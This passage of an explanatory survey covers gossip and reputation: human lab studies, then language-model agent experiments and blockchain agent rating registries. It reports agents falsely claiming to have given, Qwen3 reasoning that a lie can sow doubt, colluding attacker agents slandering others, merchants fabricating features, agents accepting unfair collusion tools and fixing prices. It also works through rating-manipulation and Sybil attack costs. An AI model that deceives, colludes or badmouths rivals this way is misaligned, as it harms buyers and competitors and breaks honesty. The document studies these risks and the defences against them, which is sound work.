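*Nasty and Noble Notes* examined more directly how a sender's interests determine which lie is useful. In one condition, the sender did better when the target did, so the sender could gain by describing an uncooperative target as cooperative. In another, the sender did better when the receiver did, so the sender could gain by describing a cooperative target as uncooperative and saving the receiver the cost of helping. The researchers predicted that people would tell more of whichever lie benefited them, and they summarized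 the result in their subtitle as "interdependence structures drive self-serving gossip".

### How listeners treat an interested speaker

Investors gave a rival's message half the weight they gave a teammate's, and a third of the weight that messages got when there was no competition. This was a heavy discount, since most rivals' messages were true. Competition also made honest reports less useful, because investors gave teammates' messages about a third less weight than messages got without competition, even though teammates lied no more than anyone else.

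Listeners don't always protect themselves this well. *Trust Me* (Agranov, Dasgupta and Schotter, 2022) tested a communication game with and without competition between senders. Competing senders lied an "inordinate" amount, and receivers failed to recognise it. The messages were general rather than gossip about a third person, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable. But it may matter that Peters and Fonseca's investors could see from the sender's colour that they were dealing with a rival, without having to work it out from the message.

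If that explains the difference, people discount a rival's word mainly when they know it comes from a rival. A traveller who reads a complaint about a hotel on TripAdvisor cannot tell that the owner of the hotel next door wrote it. Someone spreading a rumour in person can also hide the source, and avoid responsibility for the story, by saying "someone told me". *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game* describes an experiment by Francesca Giardini and colleagues, who gave people short stories, in several languages, about characters passing on information. Participants more often presented information as second-hand when it was false, and did so even more when the characters were competing for something scarce.

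In the two trust-game studies in *Is it costly to deceive?*, participants were more inclined to believe honest gossip than dishonest gossip. They also treated gossipers better if they thought the gossipers were honest, but those who were actually honest did not always get better treatment. Liars who seem honest can therefore escape the social penalty for lying, which makes it a weak deterrent.

### Why people gossip and what holds them back

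*Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* lists several motives for gossip besides profit, drawn from earlier research. People gossip to protect others, to improve their own reputation at someone else's expense, to form bonds, to vent emotions and for enjoyment. The researchers found that gossip helped cooperation only when the motive was to help others. They also argue that earlier experiments had mostly elicited helpful gossip, which would make gossip in general look better than it is. Feinberg and colleagues' game was one such experiment.

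The wish to belong to a group can appear in a laboratory within an hour or two. Peters and Fonseca asked investors to rate their social bond with other investors on a scale from 1 to 7. Without competition, they gave investors of the same colour an average of 3.6 and the rest 3.3. With competition for a 5-dollar prize, the averages were 5.3 and 2.9, although the players were anonymous and the colours meant nothing outside the game. Peters and Fonseca expect status and friendship to matter more in everyday life, where listeners know who is talking. A person there may distort a story to entertain friends or show loyalty to them, without intending to harm its subject.

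Fear of being found out is the main restraint on badmouthing. *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* describes gossip as a way to punish someone without confronting them, but a risky one if the target learns who spoke. A child who starts a rumour at school has to face the target the next day. The eBay sellers who answered complaints with complaints also discouraged buyers from speaking up, and people in a small community can retaliate in many more ways than with a bad rating. Many people also seem to dislike lying, regardless of the consequences. That would explain why so many investors told their rivals the truth, and Agranov and colleagues include this aversion to lying in their model of communication.

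Exclusion harms targets beyond the opportunities they lose. Feinberg and colleagues cite research in which exclusion produced brain responses similar to those caused by physical injury. According to *Girls, Aggressive?*, children targeted by relational aggression report more depression, anxiety and distress than other children. Being anxious or unhappy may also make a child easier to exclude, which could explain some of this difference.

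Exclusion can also make people more or less cooperative afterwards. The free riders in Feinberg and colleagues' game became more generous, but the researchers note that in other experiments excluded people became less cooperative. They suggest that their own players gave more because another exclusion would have cost them a whole round's earnings. That incentive works only if the gossip is accurate, because a player who already contributes everything can't avoid a false bad note by contributing more.

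## Experiments with language-model agents that report on each other

Researchers have begun to run similar games with language models in place of people. The most detailed example is ALIGN (Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network), which Zhu and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Its agents report on each other in free text, which the formulas and scripted simulations leave out. Other researchers have built simulated markets in which language models buy and sell, to see whether reputation keeps sellers honest.

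### The donation game

In ALIGN's main experiment, nine agents play a donation game. In each round, two agents meet as donor and recipient. The donor can give up 1 unit so that the recipient gains 5, or refuse. No two agents meet twice, so a recipient can never donate in return. A self-interested agent will therefore give only if it expects other agents to reward it later, a mechanism called indirect reciprocity.

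Nine agents form 36 pairs, so the game runs for 36 rounds, and each agent has four turns as donor and four as recipient. Each agent ends up with 4 × 5 − 4 × 1 = 16 units if everyone always gives, and gains nothing if everyone refuses.

Only the recipient sees what the donor did. In the version with gossip, the recipient then posts a message of under 150 words in one of five tones: praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism. In the paper's examples, a mocking recipient jokes that a donor who gave nothing may be building a secret stash, while a critical one warns others to be wary of trusting the donor. Every message stays in a public log that all the agents can read before they act.

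Each agent uses its language model in an action module, which decides whether to give, and a gossip module, which writes the messages. After each round, the agent writes itself a note on how to increase its payoff. The prompt describes the agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and contains no instruction to cooperate or report truthfully.

### When honest gossip supports cooperation

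Zhu and colleagues first worked out what rational players would do. Let c be the cost of a gift, b its value to the recipient, and γ the discount factor, which is how much a payoff on the next turn counts compared with the same payoff now. Suppose that recipients always report truthfully, and that donors give to everyone except agents whom some message has accused of refusing. An agent that keeps giving then alternates between paying c and receiving b, which is worth

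−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²)

An agent that refuses saves c now but receives nothing from then on, so its total is 0. Giving is at least as good as refusing if the discount factor γ is at least c/b, which is 0.2 when c = 1 and b = 5. Zhu and colleagues set γ to 0.99, which makes continued giving worth about 198 units.

Everyone refusing to give is also an equilibrium, because if nobody acts on gossip, a giver loses 1 unit and gets nothing back. When the players know which round is the last, this is the only equilibrium. Nobody has a reason to give in the last round, so nobody has a reason to protect a reputation in the round before it, and so on back to the start. In the main experiment, the prompt therefore describes the game as continuing indefinitely, although it stops after 36 rounds.

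The proof assumes that a recipient's payoff doesn't depend on what it writes about the donor, so the recipient has no reason to lie. That assumption would fail among competitors. If the recipient gained even slightly from a fall in the donor's reputation, as a rival seller would, it would do better to lie, and these strategies don't punish liars.

Under the strategy in the proof, one accusation permanently ends all gifts to an agent, so an honest donor could lose about 198 units because of a single lie. By comparison, one false complaint lowered seller A's beta score by only 0.017. Real agents needn't follow such an unforgiving rule, but if they do, nothing in the proof protects them from badmouthing.

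### Cooperation with and without gossip

Zhu and colleagues ran the game five times with each of eight models, including four ordinary chat models and four that they classed as reasoning models. The table shows how often donors gave.

| Model | Type | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o Mini | Chat | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 8% | 60% |
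| LLaMA 4 Maverick | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | Reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | Reasoning | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Reasoning | 0% | 69% |

Gossip increased giving with every model, usually by far more than chance could explain. The results for Gemini, Kimi and Qwen3 varied a lot between runs, with standard errors of 16 to 24 percentage points.

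The strongest reasoning models followed the incentives closely. With a discount factor of 0.1, where theory predicts no giving, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner never gave and o4-mini gave 1% of the time. At 0.5, they gave 80% and 97% of the time, respectively. GPT-4o Mini always gave, even at 0.1, against the interest its prompt told it to pursue. Following incentives helps cooperation when honesty is rewarded, but a model that gives only because it benefits might also lie about a competitor if that benefited it.

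The other models' behaviour depended heavily on details of the set-up. When the researchers removed the agents' notes to themselves, Kimi and Qwen3 stopped giving, while LLaMA gave every time. In a variant where both players decide simultaneously whether to give, gossip raised LLaMA's rate of giving only from 0% to 17%. A result for one model with one prompt is therefore weak evidence about how another agent would behave, especially since all eight models date from 2024 and 2025.

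### Do words carry more than a score?

Zhu and colleagues also replaced the written messages with a single digit, 1 for approval and 0 for a warning. With four models, donors still gave at least 99% of the time. With the other four they gave less than with written gossip:

| Model | Written gossip | 1 or 0 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 94% | 81% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 73% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 47% |
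| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 69% | 36% |

The researchers conclude that such signals cannot replace language, but their data support this only weakly. With five runs per condition, none of the four differences is much larger than its standard error, and DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat did slightly better with digits than with words.

The digits worked much worse when nobody had told the agents what they meant. The rate for o4-mini fell to 20%, and one of its donors refused, reasoning that a signal without an agreed meaning couldn't bring it any future reward. Praise and criticism in words don't require this agreement because language models already understand them. That helps honest reporters, but it would help slanderers just as much. A false complaint in plain language would work in any marketplace where agents read text, even one without a scoring rule.

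ALIGN doesn't measure how much a single false message changes a reader's decision, or whether it outweighs several true ones. It is therefore still unclear whether free text does more damage than scores.

### Lies that nobody asked for

Some agents misreported without being told to. In one example from Zhu and colleagues, a donor agent called Jack gave to Kate, an agent running on Qwen3. Kate reported that Jack had refused, condemned him and advised future agents to withhold cooperation. Kate also wrote that reliable feedback was essential. Gemini made the opposite error and thanked a donor for cooperating after the donor had refused.

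Kate had nothing to gain from accusing Jack, so this was probably a mistake. A reader of the log couldn't have known that, and the harm to Jack would have been the same if Kate had meant it.

Such errors seem to have been rare. In the donation game, Zhu and colleagues found that reasoning models praised 99.4% of gifts and chat models praised 97.6%. False accusations of generous donors are unlikely to have exceeded the remaining 0.6% and 2.4%, which also include neutral messages. Peters and Fonseca's human investors lied in about one message in five even when they had nothing to gain. The comparison is rough because the investors reported exact amounts and could exaggerate, but these models look more reliable than people when they have no reason to lie.

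Some agents lied constantly when they had a reason to. In another version of the game, donors also reported on their own actions, so a donor could refuse to give and then claim to have given. The next table shows the three models that did worst.

| Model | Gave, original game | Gave, with self-reports | Truthful self-reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 94% | 15% | 15% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 73% | 22% | 49% |
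| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 69% | 0% | 36% |

LLaMA refused 85% of the time and lied just as often. The other five models reported truthfully at least 88% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner never lied.

Qwen3 wrote a note explaining one of its lies. It predicted that the recipient would report the refusal truthfully, but that later agents might not know which of the two conflicting reports to believe. A seller could use the same reasoning against a rival, since a false complaint can do damage even if it only makes readers unsure.

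The agents used these lies to praise themselves, but didn't benefit from them. LLaMA's agents earned an average of 2.2 units after discounting, compared with 14.5 in the original game. Nobody told the agents to lie. The prompt only instructed them to maximise their own payoff, and with three of the eight models this was enough to produce false reports on a large scale.

### Two attackers who lie and cheat

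Zhu and colleagues also tested deliberate slander by adding two colluding attackers that always refuse to give, falsely praise each other and falsely criticise the regular agents. With most of the eight models, the regular agents earned a higher average payoff than the attackers. The researchers attribute this to capable models comparing public reports with one another, discounting invented criticism and no longer giving to agents that keep refusing.

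Their conference slides omit the word "most" from the result. The exceptions matter because an honest agent in an open marketplace can't choose which models its potential customers run on.

The attackers were easy to catch because an honest recipient could report them each time they refused to give. After a few rounds, the log would contain accusations against an attacker from several agents, and readers would have good reason to ignore what it wrote about others. A seller that does good work and lies about one competitor would not build up such a record.

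Suppose agent B gives on all four of its turns as donor. As recipient, it reports truthfully on three donors and falsely accuses the fourth, agent A, which also gives every time. The log then contains four positive messages about B, and three positive messages and one accusation about A. If readers computed beta scores from these messages, B would have 5/6 = 0.833 and A would have 4/6 = 0.667.

Comparing reports would not show that B's complaint about A is false. Only A and B saw the gift, and an agent that really did refuse once would also have three compliments and one complaint. A knows that B lied, but it never meets B again and has no turn in the game to respond. TRAVOS and the other filters for lying raters would also have trouble detecting the lie, since B's other reports are all accurate.

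The payoff comparison is also a poor measure of the harm to the victims. Suppose the attack reduced the regular agents' average from 16 units to 10 and left the attackers with 2. The regular agents would be 8 units ahead despite losing more than a third of their income. An average can also hide one agent's large loss. If everyone believed a false accusation made after A's first gift, A would finish the game with −1 unit instead of 16, while the average for the other agents might hardly change.

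The donation game also gives the attackers little reason to slander anyone. A donor meets one recipient and decides whether to give to it, so refusing one agent doesn't free up a gift for another. By contrast, a buyer who avoids one translation agent usually hires another. The attackers criticised the regular agents because the researchers had designed the attack to include criticism.

The test still shows that many language models, without any special filter, can resist slander from agents that also cheat. This should reduce the profit from the crudest attacks, such as registering agents that do no honest business and only file complaints. The test doesn't cover a trader that deals honestly but lies about a single rival, the case that matters most for competition between businesses.

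### Gossip combined with scores

The harm from a lie that others believe depends partly on whether the target can rebuild its reputation. ALIGN pairs agents at random, so even an agent that everyone shuns still gets turns as donor, when it can earn new praise by giving.

Zhu and colleagues contrast ALIGN with RepuNet, which Ren and colleagues proposed in 2025. RepuNet's agents keep explicit reputation scores for one another, update them from direct encounters and gossip, and use them to decide which connections to keep. An agent that cuts a connection because of false gossip stops collecting the first-hand evidence that could correct its mistake, so slander could last longer in such a system than in ALIGN.

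Another objection, from Zhu and colleagues, is that RepuNet starts with some altruistic agents. The cooperation in RepuNet therefore doesn't show what purely self-interested agents would do. Businesses' agents will probably be closer to purely self-interested when they deal with competitors.

### What ratings do in simulated markets

ALIGN includes a market with six sellers and six buyers, in which a customised product sells for 3 units. A high-quality product is worth 6 units to the buyer and costs the seller 1 to make. A low-quality one is worth 3 and costs nothing to make. An honest seller therefore earns 2 and its buyer gains 3, while a seller that cheats by delivering low quality earns 3 and its buyer gains nothing.

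The effect of public reviews varied widely by model. With DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner, the share of high-quality products rose from 11% to 99%. With GPT-4o Mini it rose only from 0% to 13%, and with o4-mini it was already 82% without reviews. Only buyers could write reviews, but sellers could read reviews of their competitors.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* tested a different remedy in a market called TruthMarketTwin, with GPT-4o on both sides. Each seller privately chooses whether to make a high- or low-quality product and whether to advertise it truthfully. Under the first set of rules, buyers can only rate the seller after the purchase. Under the second, a seller can also attach a warrant, which is a deposit that goes to the buyer if the advertisement turns out to be false. The seller's profit on each item is

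price − production cost − deposit, if a buyer proves the advertisement false

and the price depends on the advertised quality, while the cost depends on the true quality.

With ratings alone, the sellers misrepresented their products. Warrants reduced the deception and left the market better off, even when researchers sent the sellers messages that put them under financial pressure. An earlier experiment with language-model sellers and human buyers produced the same pattern.

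Warrants would also resist badmouthing better than ratings do. A false claim on a warrant fails because the platform checks the product against the advertisement before paying. This works only if someone can check the product, which is easier for a stapler than for a translated contract. TruthMarketTwin didn't test this with rival sellers, whose messages go only to other sellers.

### Services that buyers can't judge

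Some services are hard to judge even after the customer has paid. A driver may not know whether the car needed the repair, and a client who can't read the target language may not know whether a translation is sound. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated such a market with GPT-5.1 playing four experts and four consumers.

Each consumer has either a small problem or a big one, with equal probability. An expensive treatment costs the expert 6 units and solves both. A cheap one costs 2 and solves only the small problem. A solved problem is worth 10 to the consumer. The expert sees which problem the consumer has and can then cheat in three ways:

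- use the cheap treatment on a big problem;
- use the expensive treatment on a small problem;
- charge for the expensive treatment after using the cheap one.

Honest treatment at competitive prices would give the eight agents a total of 24 units per round. If the experts always use the cheap treatment, theory predicts a total of 12.

Erlei and Meub ran 15 markets of 16 rounds in each condition. In half the conditions, consumers could recognise an expert they had used before. This often reduced undertreatment and overcharging slightly, but it increased unnecessary treatment and had no consistent effect on the market's total earnings. The experts kept trying to cheat unless the researchers gave them a concern for others. Consumers looked mainly for low prices and largely ignored the experts' incentives.

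Reputation in this market was private. A cheated consumer could avoid the expert but couldn't warn anyone else, so an expert that cheated one of its four potential customers kept its reputation with the other three. In ALIGN's market, where reviews were public, reputation made a large difference with several models. Public reviews are a plausible reason for the contrast, though the two studies also used different models and games, which may explain it instead. Making reviews public to get their benefits also exposes a marketplace to the risk of badmouthing.

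The consumers' focus on price might protect a slandered expert if it led them to ignore bad reports about cheap sellers. But Allouah and colleagues' AI shoppers responded strongly to a 0.1-star difference in ratings. How much reputation matters may depend on how a marketplace displays it. The shoppers saw every product's rating on the page, while GPT-5.1's consumers had to work out from their own history which experts had cheated them.

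### Sellers that lie under competition

Yang and colleagues' experiment came closer to modelling rivalry. The language models acting as merchants in their market could see competitors' current listings. The prompt showed each merchant only some of its product's true features. The researchers counted a listing as containing a fabrication if it claimed a feature the product didn't have, such as waterproofing.

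The prompt instructed the merchants to be honest, but under competitive pressure they still fabricated 63% to 80% of the time, depending on the model. Each figure is based on 150 listings. Rewording the instruction didn't reliably prevent fabrication.

Lower ratings reduced lying only with the help of a short note, which the software added when a merchant's score fell. The note suggested that the merchant reconsider behaviour that might have lost it sales, and merchants who received it fabricated much less. Those whose ratings stayed high whatever they wrote never received the note and kept lying. Explaining the reputation rule in the prompt alone didn't make merchants correct themselves in the same way.

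A marketplace might lower the standing of raters it catches making false complaints, but an AI agent may not connect the penalty with the lie. A person who loses customers after spreading a rumour will probably suspect the reason, while an agent may need its software to point out the connection.

The study's results also partly address the question of motive, since competition was enough to make models deceive buyers even when they were explicitly told not to. But the merchants could write only about their own products. A model trained to avoid harming others might invent a feature for its own raincoat but refuse to invent a leak in a competitor's.

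### Would agents disparage a competitor?

Some experiments on collusion suggest that agents might not refuse to badmouth rivals. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents secret tools for colluding in two games, one of bluffing and one of managing a shared resource. They told the agents that the tools were unfair and harmed the other players. Across 12 models and six versions of the prompt, most agents consistently accepted the tools after acknowledging that they were unfair. But because the researchers supplied the tools, the results don't show that an agent would think of badmouthing by itself.

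Agents have thought of other anticompetitive tactics by themselves. *Emergent Price-Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* describes eight-round auctions in which rival agents could message one another. No prompt suggested collusion, but every model tested used the messages to agree on minimum prices and enforce them. Competitors that can communicate may therefore find it more profitable to collude than to attack each other. Badmouthing might become more attractive if customers also read the messages, or if one seller refused to join the cartel.

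Agents' stated plans are an unreliable guide to what they will do. *Colosseum* (2026) studied groups of agents that were supposed to cooperate on a task while some of them colluded. Colluders could affect the rest by spreading misinformation, and their success depended on their persuasion tactics and on who could communicate with whom. But agents based on Kimi-K2 models often discussed collusion and then didn't carry it out, while other agents colluded without having said they would. An agent may therefore discuss ruining a rival's reputation without filing a complaint, or file one without mentioning the idea first.

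None of these experiments combined the necessary conditions, which are a competitor whose loss is the agent's gain, customers who read the agent's reports, and the freedom to report falsely or selectively without being told to. ALIGN's attackers had readers, but they had no competitor and were designed to lie. The merchants in Yang and colleagues' market couldn't write about their competitors. These studies therefore don't test whether agents badmouth rivals unprompted, but they make it plausible, because models have lied to win sales, lied in public reports about themselves and accepted an unfair advantage over others.

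Researchers could easily build a direct test from ALIGN's market by letting buyers choose freely among the sellers and letting sellers buy from one another and post reviews. They would tell one group of sellers only to maximise profit, a second group to also report honestly, and a third to disparage a named rival. Because the researchers would know the quality of every product, they could count false reports, check true ones for missing facts, and measure how many sales the target lost and how many the liar gained. Repeating the test with numerical ratings would show whether written complaints do more damage.

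The experiments would also have to vary the number of sellers. The arithmetic for sellers A and B suggests that badmouthing benefits a seller most when it has only two or three close rivals. Language models may depart from that pattern. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) found that interaction can amplify or even reverse the preferences of individual models, and that these effects don't grow in proportion to group size. Honest reporting among nine agents is therefore weak evidence that agents would report honestly in a marketplace of 9,000.

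## Ratings and incidents among deployed AI agents

Nobody has yet run that test, but AI agents already have public ratings, and at least two detailed accounts describe an agent spreading an accusation. The ratings are in registries that follow ERC-8004, a standard for registries on public blockchains. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so nobody can quietly change old entries. The registries opened on Ethereum on January 29, 2026, and a few days later on BNB Chain and Base, where fees are lower. Xiong and colleagues collected every rating on all three up to May 13, when about 173,000 agents had been registered by their owners.

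### How ERC-8004 works

Registering an agent gives it an identity number, which can point to a file describing the agent's services. A rating is a number with tags that name what it measures, such as "uptime", and the rater can add a link to further details. The contract (the program on the blockchain that runs the registry) accepts ratings from any account except those of the agent's owner and authorised operators. An owner can get around this by opening another account.

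A rater can withdraw a rating, and anyone can reply to it. A target of slander can therefore answer in public, which the sellers in the older simulations couldn't do, but the reply doesn't change the agent's average rating. The owners of 8.5% of agents on Base had replied to ratings, while almost no owners on the other two blockchains had.

In the August 2025 draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a client could give feedback on an agent only if the agent had authorised it to do so when accepting its task. A rival would have had to become a client before it could complain, but a dishonest agent could have refused to authorise clients who seemed likely to criticise it. The deployed registries don't require any authorisation.

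There is also no official score. Software can query the contract for the mean of an agent's ratings, limited to chosen raters and tags. According to the standard, counting every rater exposes the score to Sybil attacks, and better scoring is left to outside services. Xiong and colleagues mostly analysed the plain mean over all raters, which is the easiest score to attack. They argue that the recommended alternatives don't yet solve the problem, because no established service tells users which raters to trust.

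### One rating against 1,552

The contract accepts any number between −10³⁸ and 10³⁸, so a single rating can outweigh all the others. Suppose an agent has n ratings with a mean of m. They add up to nm. If an attacker adds one rating of x, the new mean is

(nm + x)/(n + 1)

The attacker wants this to equal some target t:

nm + x = (n + 1)t

x = (n + 1)t − nm

The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. To bring it down to 0, the attacker needs

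x = 1,553 × 0 − 1,552 × 99.9 = −155,044.8

One rating of about −155,000 cancels an agent's 1,552 nearly perfect ones. A rival with a score of 95 could overtake that agent by submitting a rating of only about −7,510. A longer record gives no real protection, because an attacker can offset ten times as many ratings by entering a number ten times as large, for the same fee.

The rules permit what this example describes, but Xiong and colleagues don't report anyone doing it. On Base they found 20 negative values and 764 above 100, and nearly all the high ones were revenue figures that raters had put in the rating field. A rating of −155,000 would also be obvious to anyone who looked at the individual entries.

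Restricting ratings to the range from 0 to 100 would stop this attack but not slower ones. The attacker would then need 81 ratings of zero to push the same agent below 95. At the median fee, those ratings would cost about 22 cents on Base and $4.46 on Ethereum. Most agents are easier targets, since the average rated agent on Base has 4.3 ratings. If an agent has four ratings of 100, one false rating of zero lowers its score to 80.

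Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the mean with a median or a trimmed mean, which ignores the most extreme ratings. They would also limit each rater's influence, since one account on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. Even a median would give little protection to an agent with four ratings, because five false zeros would bring it down to zero and cost just over a cent.

The registry has no fixed scale, so even truthful ratings can do the same damage as false ones. Some raters used the tag "reachable" with a value of 1 to mean "yes". If an agent has nine ratings of 100 and someone truthfully reports that it is reachable, its mean falls to 90.1. Averaging only ratings with the same tag doesn't fully solve this, because raters used the tag "review" both for scores out of 5 and for scores out of 100, so a perfect 5 would look like a terrible score out of 100. Xiong and colleagues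 suggest a shared list that fixes the unit and range of each tag.

### What the ratings contained

The table summarises the ratings on the three blockchains. The last row covers only agents that had ratings from both flagged and unflagged accounts.

| | Ethereum | BNB Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Accounts that gave ratings | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median cost of one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
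| Ratings with no evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Raters flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged raters | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with ratings only from flagged raters | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median effect of flagged ratings on an agent's score | +11.0 | −9.1 | −0.2 |

Xiong and colleagues counted a rating as having evidence if the linked file named a payment or a task. An interaction could have taken place without such a file, so they also checked whether raters on Base had ever made the kind of digital-dollar payment that agents there normally use, and found that only 6.2% had.

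The few declared payments aren't much better evidence, because nobody verifies them and a rater on ERC-8004 can make one up. Expedia, by contrast, could check its own bookings. On Base, flagged accounts wrote 92.6% of the ratings that cited a payment and the same share of those with no evidence.

To find Sybils, the researchers traced where each account got its first funds and flagged groups of raters that led back to the same source. This method can flag unrelated raters, since strangers who withdrew money from the same exchange might share a first funder, as might customers of a company that sets up accounts for them. But other evidence points to coordination. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts that each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the accounts never made another transaction.

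Although rating fees are low, few agents had a competitor worth slandering. Among agents on Base with payments that Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median agent had received $0.70 in total. The researchers present the fact that this is 259 times the median cost of a rating as a sign of how vulnerable the system is. But $0.70 is also roughly the most that a rival could have gained by taking all of that agent's recorded business. The total leaves out payments that the researchers couldn't attribute to one agent, and the mean was higher, at $16.74.

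Many registered agents also do no business. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file listing at least one service. OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, which analyzed Ethereum up to June 9, found that about 95% of agents had no recorded clients. Most ratings came from ordinary accounts, and registered agents rarely rated each other. AI agents can use ordinary accounts without registering, so these ratings may have come from people or AI agents. The registry is therefore poor evidence of how AI agents treat competitors.

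### Higher scores on Ethereum, lower scores on BNB Chain

To measure the effect of the flagged ratings, Xiong and colleagues removed them and recalculated each agent's score. On Ethereum, the flagged ratings had raised the median score by 11 points. They look like ballot stuffing, because the effect was largest, at 15.9 points, among agents that offered a service and so had something to gain from a good reputation.

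Most of the flagged ratings on BNB Chain don't look like attacks on competitors, although they lowered the median score by 9.1 points, as badmouthing would. If they were attacks, they would be the first large-scale evidence of badmouthing among AI agents.

One group of 20 linked accounts wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of all ratings on BNB Chain. The group rated 312 agents, and 73% of its ratings were exactly 70. Its most common pair of tags was "personality" and "fragment". On its busiest day, it filed 6,295 ratings. This pattern suggests that a program was filling in a template, perhaps to make the registry look active.

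A score of 70 is mediocre, but it still lowers any higher average. An agent whose only rating is 90 drops to an average of 80 if it gets a 70. An attacker who wanted to ruin the agent could have submitted 0, or −155,000, for the same fee. A competitor would also have little reason to give the same score to hundreds of agents.

Most of the agents whose scores fell also weren't obvious rivals. Only 23 of the 154 agents behind the BNB Chain figure had a valid file listing a service, so the other 131 had no advertised business to lose. Some of the templated ratings could still be deliberate attacks, since the study didn't check whether the accounts that gave low scores belonged to competitors.

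### Anduin: scores made only from payments

If false ratings are this cheap, a marketplace could ignore ratings and look at what buyers pay for. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposed such a system in November, using 66 million payments made through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a service as part of an ordinary web request. The payments totalled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent. The researchers work at Circle, which issues the digital dollar used for most of these payments, so they have an interest in payment records being useful.

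Anduin gives each buyer its own ranking. It starts from the providers the buyer already pays, finds their other customers, and looks at where else those customers spend money. Suppose the bank's agent has paid a dictionary service $10, and another client has paid $6 each to the dictionary service and translation agent A. These payments form a chain from the bank through the dictionary service and the other client to A. The simplest version uses the max-flow method, which gives A a score of 6 here.

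Rival B can create a fake client that pays the dictionary service $7 and then pays B $7. B's score is now 7, so it ranks above A. B gets the second payment back, minus a small fee, but the first goes to an honest business. Ramji and colleagues prove that an attacker's score cannot exceed what it pays to honest providers, however many accounts it opens. Faking clients therefore costs much more than filing ERC-8004 ratings.

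The researchers calculated the minimum an attacker would have to spend to put a new provider at the top of the rankings of 813 real buyers. They compared the best version of Anduin with collaborative filtering, a common method that recommends whatever the largest number of similar customers use.

| | Collaborative filtering | Anduin |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of first place with all 813 buyers | $358 | $8,259 |
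| Cost of first place with the biggest buyer | $1.86 | $291 |
| Buyers whose next new provider was ranked first | 23.2% | 22.8% |

Anduin predicts buyers' choices about as well as collaborative filtering and costs 23 times as much to manipulate across the whole group. The prediction test used past payments by buyers who hadn't seen the rankings, so it doesn't show how much business ranking first would bring.

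Anduin ends badmouthing in a narrow sense, because nobody can file a complaint and B's extra payments can never lower A's score. B can stop buying from A, but that matters only if B's accounts were among A's customers. However, B can still pay to overtake A in the ranking, which is a more expensive form of ballot stuffing. If the bank hires whichever translation agent ranks first, A then loses the job just as it would if B had slandered it.

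The expense should deter many attackers. Those 813 buyers spent $41,331 in 90 days, so B would have to win a fifth of that just to recover the $8,259, before paying for the work. Targeting one large customer's ranking is more attractive, because the biggest buyer spent $12,612 and first place in its ranking costs only 2.3% of that.

The cost could also be lower than these figures. When B's fake client pays the dictionary service, it receives dictionary lookups, which a translation agent may need anyway. The proof also assumes that the attacker doesn't control any provider that the buyer already pays. If B already supplies the bank with another service, its fake clients can make both payments to B, and the attack costs only the fees.

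Like the older methods that count only endorsements, Anduin gives honest clients no way to complain. It counts a payment in the provider's favour even if the provider cheated the client. In the x402 data, 51% of buyer-provider pairs dealt with each other only once, and a single payment looks the same whether or not the client was satisfied. The researchers also tried counting the number of days on which a client paid, which gives more weight to clients who return. This raised the share of correct predictions to 25.5%. They left it out of the main cost comparison because they couldn't convert the time an attacker would have to wait into a monetary cost.

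A new provider has no score until a customer linked to the buyer pays it, so B doesn't need to do anything to stay ahead of it until then.

### AgentValve: a limit on the money at risk

Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, keep negative feedback but limit the damage that any group of accounts can do. In their system, trust is an amount of money. If agent Y trusts A for $10, payments that rely on that link can't exceed $10 at any one time. A buyer can pay a seller only if a chain of such links connects them and has enough unused trust. The contract then sends the money to the seller and sets aside the same amount of trust on every link until the buyer gives feedback:

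- Positive feedback frees the trust and creates or strengthens a direct link from the buyer to the seller.
- Neutral feedback frees the trust and changes nothing else.
- Negative feedback permanently destroys the trust that the payment used.

This protects buyers from inflated reputations. If honest agents trust an attacker's accounts for a total of $20, they can't lose more than $20 to those accounts at once, whether the attacker has three accounts or 10,000. Losses can exceed that limit over time, because if a buyer doesn't notice a fraud before the feedback deadline, the trust becomes available again and the seller can repeat the fraud.

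Sellers have less protection from slander. Suppose B buys something for $10 from X, an honest agent, and leaves positive feedback. B now has a $10 link to X. X trusts Y, and Y trusts A. B then pays A $10 through this chain and receives good work, but leaves negative feedback. The system destroys $10 of trust on each link. Buyers who reach A through Y can now spend $10 less with A. X and Y also lose $10 of the trust between them, although they had nothing to do with the job.

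B has destroyed $20 of trust between honest agents and paid honest agents $20, half of it to A. Zhang and colleagues prove that the damage can never exceed

(H − 1) × the amount the attacker has paid honest agents

where H is the largest number of links allowed in a chain. With H = 3, the limit in this example is $40. The researchers note that the limit is deliberately loose.

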